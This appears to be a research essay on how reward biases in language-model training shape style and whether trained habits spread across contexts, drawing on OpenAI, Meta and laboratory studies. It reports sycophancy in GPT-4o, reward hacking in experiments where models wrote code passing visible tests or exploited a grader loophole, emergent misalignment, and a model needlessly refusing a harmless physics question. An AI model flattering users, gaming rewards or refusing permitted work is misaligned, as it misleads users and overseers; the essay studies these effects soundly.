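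Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for a pair of essays on the minimum wage, but not for a pair on whether vaccines cause autism, where equally convincing answers would mean that at least one was misleading. The paired score is therefore valid only for topics on which informed people disagree. The score for opposing views comes closer to measuring only a surface feature, because an essay with a paragraph of concessions would score higher than one without, even if the concessions were false or the user didn't want them.

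On a question with a clear answer, Anthropic's score for opposing views would be more likely than the other company's rule to reward balanced phrasing. Because this score is separate from the main even-handedness score, it does little harm as a measurement, but it would matter much more if it were used as a reward. A small audit would show whether either grader favors such phrasing, by comparing the scores for answers to a hundred factual questions, each written with and without a sentence beginning "Others disagree".

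Users seem to value a neutral stance. In a Stanford study reported by Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and more users trusted the models when they were prompted to take a neutral stance. But Arena voters tend to prefer a positive tone to a neutral one. Chen and colleagues had a model label the tone of Arena answers, and neutral answers lost to positive ones 59% of the time and to very positive ones 64% of the time. Training on both votes and a neutrality score would therefore push a model toward a cheerful voice that presents both sides.

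The traits Anthropic uses in training include a statement, written in Claude's voice, that its role is to inform and not to "challenge existing beliefs". This rule is sensible for a conversation about abortion, but a model that applied it everywhere would be a poor judge of a business plan.

### Criticism

Voters' preferences work against a developer who wants a model to give frank feedback. In the same Arena data, answers with a negative tone lost to neutral ones 64% of the time, to positive ones 71% and to very positive ones 78%. The "negative" label covers dismissive and frustrated answers as well as mildly critical ones, so some of this is surely a dislike of rudeness. But very negative answers beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who had asked for a roast.

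Pressure of this kind can encourage flattery. Developers now test for this problem, which became notorious with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. In a common kind of sycophancy test, the user asserts something false or objects to a correct answer, and the model passes if it disagrees with the user. But a model can pass by being stubborn. A model that rejects 90% of false claims and 90% of true ones scores 90% if every claim in the test is false, but only 50% if half of them are true, the same as random guessing.

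In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases and from a wrong answer to a correct one in 43.5%. The study counts both as sycophancy because the chatbot yielded to pressure, but a reward that penalized all yielding would have discouraged about three improvements for every harmful concession.

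Criticism also has surface markers: no compliment at the start, a list of weaknesses, and a firm verdict. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, wrote some of these into a reward. Its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes RL on open-ended requests in which the model compared answers using a written rubric. One rule forbade opening with praise for the user or the question, and another forbade sentences explaining why the answer was good. Such rules are easy to check, and few readers want openers like "Great question!"

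The report also acknowledges that, as a side effect, the rubric may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of taste, because it discourages disclaimers and hedges and rewards a single clear recommendation. A user who asks whether to leave a job might get a firm "yes" when "it depends on your savings" would have been the better answer. Because the rubric was for general requests, it could reward this assertive manner directly in many contexts.

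### Repairing the rubrics

An experiment on length produced a side effect similar to Moonshot's. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a standard reward model while deducting points for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its multiple-choice accuracy held up. The same training without the deduction changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. One possible reason is that the model shortened its answers by leaving out qualifications.

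Lamparth and colleagues argue that the features a reward wrongly favors tend to occur together, so suppressing one can shift the pressure to another. A test on a fixed set of answers won't reveal this shift, because it appears only in what the model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published fixes for such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

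*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the obvious fix for padding, which is to add a rubric item that forbids it. Training on the usual medical rubrics had lengthened a model's answers from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and a judge without the rubric preferred them to the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. Adding two general items, one requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and the other requiring it to be correct, only shortened the answers to 8,457 characters and raised the win rate to 4.3%. This small effect isn't surprising, because two more items carry little weight in rubrics that average about 26. The new items are also all-or-nothing, so a model that cuts half of its padding gains no points.

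Their own method scores each sentence. Precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, and recall is the old coverage score. The reward, in its simplest form, is

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A grader decides whether a sentence is necessary by matching it to rubric items. Each item is worth one credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. In the fever example, the six-sentence answer has a recall of 0.6. If every sentence is useful and correct, its precision is 1 and its F is 0.75. The other answer has a recall of 0.8, but if only 16 of its 40 sentences qualify, its precision is 0.4 and its F is about 0.53, so the short answer now scores higher.

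With this reward, the answers averaged 3,533 characters and won 68.0% of comparisons with the original model's, while coverage fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. It is the most convincing repair of the group. But before scoring, Ryu and colleagues discard greetings, section headers and transitional phrases because these carry no content. The reward therefore fixes thoroughness but doesn't penalize headings or an opening compliment, so the model might still put headings in a birthday rhyme.

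Other repairs target rubrics that an evasive answer can satisfy. An item such as "acknowledges that symptoms vary" gives a point to almost any hedge. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates weak answers on purpose, finds faults that the rubric misses and adds items to catch them. It then deletes any item that a weak model meets noticeably more often than a strong one, or that a reviewing model flags as one an evasive answer could meet. In the first round, these deletions cut the average rubric from 31.0 items to 26.7 and raised the rank correlation with experts' own rubrics from 0.395 to 0.408, a small gain, but one achieved with a shorter rubric. However, if strong models use more headings than weak ones, an item that rewards headings will pass the comparison between them.

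A poor rubric can make a grader less accurate than having no rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested two small graders on pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more polished style. Without a rubric, the graders picked the better answer 50.3% and 61.0% of the time. Good rubrics raised this to 58.5% and 74.7%, and poor ones lowered it to 39.6% and 49.3%. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they distinguished the better answer from the worse, so the sorting itself accounts for some of the gap. The paper's remedy is to train the grader to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it, and to judge without it if it is misleading. On the full benchmark, this raised one grader's accuracy from 81.3% to 87.8%, but the other's only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

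The audits give strong evidence that many graders reward length, layout or coverage beyond what the content justifies. For neutrality and criticism, the evidence comes more from the wording of the rules than from measurement. The audits don't show whether a rewarded style spreads to other kinds of task. A model that writes 9,195 characters about a fever might still write a four-line rhyme in four lines. Even the studies that trained models on rubrics tested them on the same kinds of question, using medical questions after medical training and science questions after science training.

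## What developers' incident reports show

Developers' incident reports are the best evidence that, in models used by millions of people, a style rewarded in one context can spread to others. These incidents happened during full-scale training, with many rewards acting at once, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But developers rarely train a second copy of a model without the suspected reward, so they have to infer the cause from the behavior.

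The developers explained these behaviors in widely varying detail. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to one reward. It traced the flattery of a GPT-4o update to a batch of changes, but not to any one of them. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to please human voters but did not publish how. When OpenAI toned down the reassuring manner of GPT-5.2 Instant, it did not say what had caused it.

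### Goblins in OpenAI's models

The first sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

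Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which is set through a system prompt. The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

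A playful prompt alone could explain that concentration, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher. Comparing outputs for the same task is the right method because ideal training depends only on the reward differences between answers to the same prompt.

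However, the comparison didn't hold the rest of the answer fixed. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replacing "goblin" with "snag" in the same answers and scoring them again. The outcome differs little, since a word that accompanies the rewarded style becomes more common either way.

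During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, but rates that grow by the same proportion can still be very unequal. For example, if goblins start out in 1 of every 100 Nerdy replies and 1 of every 10,000 others, and training quadruples both rates, they end up in 1 of every 25 Nerdy replies and 1 of every 2,500 others. In a million replies, of which 25,000 are Nerdy, goblins would then appear in 1,000 Nerdy replies and 390 others.

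The narrowness of a behavior is how often it appears in its training context minus its average rate in other contexts. In the example, narrowness rises from 0.99 to 3.96 percentage points, so by that measure the habit became more specific to Nerdy, even though it grew fourfold everywhere. Readers therefore also need the absolute rates to see how much the habit spread.

The released models complicate the picture further. A chart from OpenAI, as the magazine PC Gamer reads it, gives the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

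| Personality | Change in mentions | Rise on a log scale, as a share of Nerdy's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 100% |
| Quirky | +737% | 58% |
| Friendly | +265% | 35% |
| Default | +64% | 13% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below zero |

The last column applies the reasoning of the earlier toy model, in which part of every change in log-odds is common to all contexts. A rise of 64% multiplies the rate by 1.64, and the logarithm of 1.64 is 13% of the logarithm of 39.81, the multiplier for Nerdy. (The Default figure is uncertain, as another account of the chart has it falling slightly.)

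Mentions did not grow by the same proportion in every row, so something else must have affected them between the two releases. Other rewards may have reduced creature mentions in the default style, for example, or OpenAI may have changed the personality prompts. The training curves alone therefore probably overstate how far the habit spread in the product.

Mentions of goblins increased most under the personalities that sound most like Nerdy, and decreased under the two whose names suggest brevity or formality. This also suggests a model that has learned roughly where such mentions fit, rather than one with a single style for everything.

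### The feedback loop and the fixes

The loop described earlier, in which rewarded answers become SFT data, could have strengthened the habit. There is evidence for most steps of this loop. The audit suggests that the reward favored answers containing the tic, and mentions became more frequent during RL. OpenAI also searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

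The last step, from that data back to the model's habits, lacks a measurement. To get one, OpenAI would have had to train the same model on the SFT data with and without the creatures, and it reports no such comparison, so it is unclear how much the loop added to the effect of the reward. (Researchers have since reproduced goblin mentions in the laboratory, where comparisons of this sort are easier.)

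In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favored creatures from training and filtered out training examples with creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after Nerdy was retired, but the drop is weak evidence about the reward's effect. If one personality accounts for two-thirds of the mentions, retiring it removes about two-thirds of them without any change to the model.

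GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the fixes came too late. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, where few requests call for mythical creatures. OpenAI jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy", which would fit the pattern across personalities.

As a remedy, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. Such an instruction suppresses the word in one product but doesn't remove the model's tendency to use it. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

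Together, this evidence makes a strong case that a reward for one personality affected others, although OpenAI never ran the comparison that would settle it. What spread in this incident was a word, which a developer can count, but the other three incidents concern tone and layout, where the causes are harder to trace.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model began uncritically praising virtually any idea. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

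OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It had meant to make the default personality more intuitive across a variety of tasks, but got answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail on May 2. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

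Each change had looked beneficial on its own, which is less strange than it sounds. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the combined reward favors a frank reply over a flattering one by 0.3. Two proposed changes would each reduce that gap by 0.2. With either one alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.1. If β is 0.05 and the two replies started out equally likely, ideal training then makes the frank reply exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the flattering one. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 and becomes 7.4 times as likely as the frank one. Testing the changes separately would have produced a mostly frank model both times. (These numbers are invented, and the real rewards may not simply add up.)

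OpenAI's checks before the launch also missed the problem. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results on behavior generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

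OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on those same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both the training and the test.

Some expert testers who had talked to the model warned that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The company promised to treat personality and other behavioral problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

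The timing leaves little doubt that the update caused the flattery, but it is less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report training a version without the thumbs reward.

This failure also differed from the goblin failure. Users press the thumbs buttons in every kind of conversation, so the new reward could favor agreeable answers directly in all of them, without a habit spreading from one context to another. The incident shows how quickly a change in rewards can alter a model's manner, but it is weak evidence about whether habits spread.

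One of OpenAI's remedies was to let users choose among several default personalities, because no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The personalities it later offered included Nerdy.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, with a score of 1417 on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, and many readers mistook it for the model they could download. The downloadable model ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

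In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena changed its policies and released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customized entries.

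The comparisons showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. *Llama 4* (2025), from the newsletter Interconnects, calls the chat version's character "juvenile" but says the released model has "a reasonable tone".

Style control, Arena's adjustment for length and layout, lowered the chat version by three places, from second to fifth. The released model had ranked thirty places below the chat version. Length and layout therefore probably explain only part of the chat version's success, although ranks are a crude measure and The Decoder notes that the differences in score are often marginal.

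Tone may explain some of the rest. When Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone to the site's regression, the chat version was among the models that dropped in rank, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The chat version may also have been better at conversation in ways that a style adjustment shouldn't remove.

Meta described the usual stages of post-training for Maverick, ending with a light round of DPO for "corner cases related to model response quality". It didn't explain how it had customized the chat version. It could have trained the model on votes or similar data, or made many versions and kept the one voters liked best.

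*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows that either method can work. It reports 27 private Meta variants on Arena in a single month before the Llama 4 release. If a developer enters 27 equally good versions whose scores differ only through luck and style, and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard deviations above the group's mean. Selecting a version this way is an indirect influence that involves no reward.

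Singh and colleagues also tested training directly. They raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles Arena's prompts, went from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may be real improvement on the kinds of question that Arena's users ask. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and the paper discloses this.)

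Maverick is therefore good evidence that a developer can give a model a style that suits a grader. It may even be evidence against the style spreading, because Meta released a model that reviewers found much less irritating. But Meta did this by using two models, and a company that wants one model for poems, code and condolences can't do that.

The released version apparently had verbal habits too, since Meta's suggested system prompt told it to avoid phrases such as "it's important to" and "Remember…". Willison remarks in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) that such prompts sometimes reveal problems that a model had after training. The ban on goblins in Codex was another prompt of this kind.

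The published comparisons, unlike the leaderboard, could also show whether the chat version used the same style for everything. Finding the emoticons as often in answers about code or law as in jokes would mean that it did, while finding them mostly in casual chat would mean it had learned a register that suited many of Arena's visitors.

### Reassurance in GPT-5.2 Instant

The last case comes from a product announcement rather than an investigation. OpenAI concedes in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 3, 2026) that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could sound "cringe". It was sometimes overbearing and made unwarranted assumptions about what users wanted or felt. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the model began its answer with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", although the user had not suggested they were broken.

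OpenAI also describes a related tendency to answer harmless questions defensively. When asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long account of what it couldn't help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant went straight to the physics. OpenAI says the new model also makes fewer unnecessary proclamations and uses fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

The announcement prints old and new answers side by side, and much is the same after the opening line. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer to the San Franciscan's question about love still includes the reassurance that the trouble usually isn't something wrong with the person, followed by "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure". It has nine numbered headings, up from six in the old answer. Both models' answers about baseball contracts also have numbered headings. All four answers include an invitation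 near the end that starts with "If you want".

OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant for a short, moving poem about a mailman's last round, and neither used headings or lists. GPT-5.2 Instant still introduced its poem in promotional terms, as having "a quiet emotional punch". GPT-5.3 Instant dropped the introduction but ended the poem with a mailbox emoji, and it had also used emoji in the headings of its baseball answer. OpenAI chose these examples and printed one answer from each model, so they only illustrate how a model can change its layout for a poem and still keep small habits from its other answers.

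OpenAI names no cause for the reassuring tone. One plausible hypothesis is that it came from safety or mental-health evaluations, though the announcement contains no evidence for this. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said that deeply personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. A grader that checks whether a model is gentle with people in distress could easily give credit for "you're not broken", and the model could then have started saying it to people who were merely fed up with dating.

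Other causes could have produced the same tone. Arena's voters preferred warm answers to neutral ones, so a reward based on ordinary users' approval might have been enough to produce it. The phrases could also have come from an older model's answers in the SFT data, or from instructions in a system prompt.

OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations with the method it used on the goblins. It could compare RL outputs with and without a reassuring opening and check whether any reward favored the opening. If a safety reward favored it only for users in distress, but reassurance also became more common in conversations about baseball, that would be evidence that the tone had spread. If a reward based on users' approval favored it in all kinds of conversation, that reward could explain the tone without any spread.

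### Incidents that nobody noticed

No report from late 2026 seems to match the goblin audit as a study of style. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behavior and began tracking such cases regularly. The reports covered conduct such as acting without authorization or evading oversight, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), and none was about tone.

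Users still notice changes in style before developers explain them. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described a chatbot that had begun to swear. Graham Barlow, who wrote the article, noticed the swearing in a conversation about a television series, and found that colleagues and users in two Reddit threads had noticed it too. These reports are too few to establish a trend. Barlow had also written "God damn" earlier in the chat, so the model may have been matching the tone of the conversation rather than using a uniform style.

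Reported incidents are also a biased sample, because developers can only investigate what somebody notices. A goblin is easy to notice because it rarely belongs in an answer, yet OpenAI included the word in its first list only because one researcher had happened to come across a few. Overused headings, caveats and kind openings are harder to notice because they often do belong. A habit that already appears in 40% of answers can't become 175% more common, and a rise from 40% to 50% might pass for an ordinary difference between versions.

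People who like a model can also miss its habits. Mentions of goblins jumped in GPT-5.4, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his favorite model to talk to when it launched. *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade* quotes him saying so and admitting that the company had "missed the mark on model personality for awhile."

In January 2026, OpenAI described a method for finding failures that nobody has reported. A reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for signs in users' reactions that an answer didn't help them, including signs the users may not be aware of. This might well catch unwanted reassurance, since users tend to show annoyance at it, but it is less likely to catch uniformity. Someone who gets a condolence note with three headings and a summary may find it a little stiff and send it anyway. That one conversation doesn't show that thousands of other people got the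 same three headings. A developer would have to compare answers across many conversations to find that out, as OpenAI did when it counted mentions of goblins.

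## Controlled experiments on how far a trained trait spreads

Researchers who work with smaller models can run the comparison that OpenAI never ran for the goblins in its models' output. They teach a model one trait in one context, leave an identical copy alone or train it on harmless data, and count how often the trait appears in other contexts. The traits often spread beyond the training context, sometimes completely. But most of these traits are forms of misconduct, and few of the experiments measure anything a reader would call style.

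### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can make it express ill will toward people, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four families of models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. A model judge scored answers to general questions for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code, but was 93.6 after the same training on secure code.

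For Qwen3, an open model, even the secure-code control lowered the score from 93.1 to 82.1, and insecure code lowered it to 61.0. About a third of the drop from insecure code therefore came from the extra training itself, not from anything harmful in the data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests this may be because a model forgets some of its earlier safety training as it learns something new. Without a harmless control, researchers would count that forgetting as spread.

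Also in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, directions in a network's internal activations that track character traits. Pushing the activations along such a direction strengthens or weakens the trait. This gave researchers a way to test whether traits spread through a shared internal component, as assumed in the toy model with shared parameters.

Emergent misalignment seems to depend on a few shared directions in a model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions that four unrelated domains had in common before any harmful training. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*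 cautions that explanations in terms of personas may only describe a correlation, but correlation alone would not easily explain why removing the directions prevented misalignment and adding them produced it. It is unknown whether headings and caveats also depend on a few shared directions.

### Spread across system prompts

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest experiment on whether a habit learned under one system prompt stays confined to it. Their persona hierarchy model predicts that the habit will spread if the prompt calls up a persona close to the language model's default, because training then changes the shared default. If the persona is unusual, the change should be mostly local.

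They used SFT to teach four behaviors:

- mentioning goblins
- reasoning briefly about mathematics
- praising the user and confirming the user's answer to an arithmetic problem (a form of sycophancy)
- reward hacking, here mostly writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem

The experiment covered four behaviors, 15 system prompts and two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. A separate copy was trained for each combination, 120 in all. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", personas such as an angel, a merchant and an alchemist's homunculus, and a string of random characters. The training data for a behavior was the same under every prompt, so a difference in how far the behavior spread should come from the prompt.

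The measure of spread was narrowness, which is the behavior's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding prompts that ask for the behavior outright. For example, Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Reward hacking learned under the same prompt spread completely, appearing in 69.0% of answers under that prompt and 69.5% under others, a narrowness of −0.5 points.

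To measure how unusual a prompt is, Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea of persona vectors. They ran each model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text under a given prompt and averaged its activations at the last token of the input. Comparing this average with the one for the default context, which has no added system prompt, gives a distance:

d(s) = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))]

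where μ(s) is the average activation in a layer under prompt s, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is zero when they point the same way. Zhao and colleagues measured it before teaching the behavior, so the behavior itself could not affect it.

The behavior spread more narrowly as distance from the default increased. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default, but its results show the opposite. Distance accounts for roughly half of the variation between prompts in Qwen and a third in Llama, so it is a useful guide to which prompts will confine a habit, but it isn't enough to predict how far a particular habit will spread.

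Part of the correlation may have another cause. A few of the prompts describe one of the trained behaviors, such as "Keep your reasoning short and concise." Such prompts should reduce spread by acting as inoculation prompts, even if persona distance had no effect.

### Whether the persona causes the spread

Zhao and colleagues tested where the trained models stored the habits. A chat model processes the system prompt, then the user's message, then a short marker that opens the assistant's turn and is the same in every context. The researchers replaced the trained model's activations at one of these positions, in one layer, with the untrained model's activations on the same text. If the habit weakened, it depended on what the trained model had computed there.

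In models where the goblin habit stayed local, replacing the activations at the system prompt removed much of the habit, while replacing those at the marker did little. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" showed the reverse. Replacing the activations at the marker in a single layer cut its rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%. These results look much like the toy model's two numbers, with the marker carrying the shared part of the change and the system prompt carrying the part specific to a context.

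They also tried to change the spread by changing the distance. Before teaching a behavior under the prompt for a playful mentor, they trained the model to respond to web text under that prompt just as it would by default. As controls, they made the playful mentor respond like a different character, or trained on two other characters altogether. The table gives the narrowness of each behavior afterwards, in points:

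| Earlier training | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor responds like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor responds like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| "Echo" character responds like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the playful mentor prompt closer to the default made all three behaviors spread more, and reward hacking no longer stayed narrow at all. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in all nine combinations of prompt and behavior they tried. This is better evidence than the correlation because they deliberately changed the distance from the default.

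The training in the last row of the table had nothing to do with the playful mentor and left its distance almost unchanged, yet sycophancy became 9.1 points less narrow and reward hacking became 7.5 points more narrow. Extra training of any kind may therefore account for nearly half of the fall in sycophancy's narrowness.

Of the three behaviors, mentioning goblins responded least. The distance shrank by 94%, but the behavior's narrowness fell by only 17%. The model evidently still distinguished the playful prompt from the others in some way that the distance doesn't capture. Mentioning goblins is also the closest of the three to a matter of style.

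The intervention also has a simpler interpretation. A model that learns to respond the same way with and without the playful prompt has learned to ignore the prompt, so it can't tie a habit to it. On this interpretation, how far a habit spreads depends on whether the model treats two contexts differently for any reason, not only character.

A smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that character matters somewhat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give reckless financial advice under four arbitrary system prompts, then tested it on general questions. A prompt that made the model a homunculus confined the bad behavior better (narrowness 39.3 points) than a date (20.5), a code string (11.4) or a session number (8.2). This is weak evidence because only one of the four prompts gave the model a character. The experiment also shows that attaching a distinctive label to training data does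 little by itself to stop a habit from spreading.

### Why the goblins stayed local in the laboratory

The playful-mentor prompt is the first sentence of the prompt for OpenAI's Nerdy personality. Training under it produced goblin mentions that appeared mostly when the prompt was present, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. But OpenAI concluded that its own models' goblin mentions had spread from Nerdy to everything else. The difference has at least three possible explanations.

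One possible explanation is that the two groups measured different things. OpenAI reported relative growth, while narrowness is a difference between absolute rates. In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught goblin mentions under three system prompts and found that, on average, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. Even a rate as low as 0.4% could reflect spread. If the untrained model mentions goblins in 1 of every 10,000 answers, 0.4% is a fortyfold increase, about as large as the increase PC Gamer read from OpenAI's chart for Nerdy itself. In the toy model, about 38% of the change in log-odds would then be shared. If the untrained model already mentioned goblins in 0.4% of answers, the shared part would be zero. We can't distinguish these cases from the trained model's absolute rates alone.

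The models' earlier training may also have differed. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then repeated the training under one of the three prompts, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Part of this drop is trivial, since the first round alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. But the second round raised that figure to 68.0%, even though it used only one prompt. Without the first round, the same training left the figure at 0.4%.

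Earlier training on a different behavior can also affect how far a trait spreads. After the goblin lesson, sycophancy learned under another prompt had a narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. OpenAI's models had been through many stages of training, and "goblin" was already becoming more common in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. If answers with goblins then entered the SFT data without the Nerdy prompt, they would have acted like the first lesson in this experiment. This could explain why a later reward for Nerdy changed the default style. It can't fully explain any single RL run, because OpenAI saw mentions rise in both conditions during the run.

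The third difference is the training method, since OpenAI used RL, whereas Zhao and colleagues taught the model to mention goblins by SFT on answers that all contained the word. They also ran one RL experiment, in which Qwen3-4B solved coding problems under a prompt that described an expert programmer. The grader had a loophole that let the model supply its own test function, and training used no KL penalty. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the programmer prompt and in 41.8% to 54.7% under the other prompts. The rate was 53.6% even under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward.

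The habit spread completely, but this doesn't show that RL spreads habits more than SFT does. Reward hacking also spread completely after SFT under the helpful-assistant prompt, which is about as bland as the programmer prompt. Every test problem also mentioned the function that the model had learned to exploit, so the cue for cheating was always present. To isolate the effect of the training method, a test would need to train one model with SFT and another with RL to mention goblins under the playful prompt until both did so equally often, then compare how often each mentioned them under other prompts.

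The difference in measures probably explains most of the apparent conflict. In absolute terms, most of the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models also stayed where the trait was trained, in the rarely used Nerdy personality. Earlier training is a plausible cause of the rest.

### Spread across subjects

The subject of a conversation is a less explicit label for its context than a system prompt, and it seems to barely confine some traits. When Mukherjee and colleagues used only legal questions to train models to be sycophantic, the models were about as sycophantic in answers about money, security, sports and medicine. The researchers could predict each of the five models' sycophancy on new subjects from a line fitted to the other four, typically with an R² of 0.94. Unsafe advice spread less, and the typical R² for it was 0.67.

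*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar ranking. After training in a single domain, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up appeared strongly in advice about health, careers and car maintenance, while an "evil" character appeared more weakly. One possible reason is that earlier safety training suppresses the evil character more than it suppresses flattery. If so, it might also do little to stop a harmless habit, such as adding headings, from spreading.

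However, all of these tests used requests for advice, and none used a request for something like a poem. Someone who asks about a contract and someone who asks about a rash both want an explanation, and they can reasonably expect it in much the same register.

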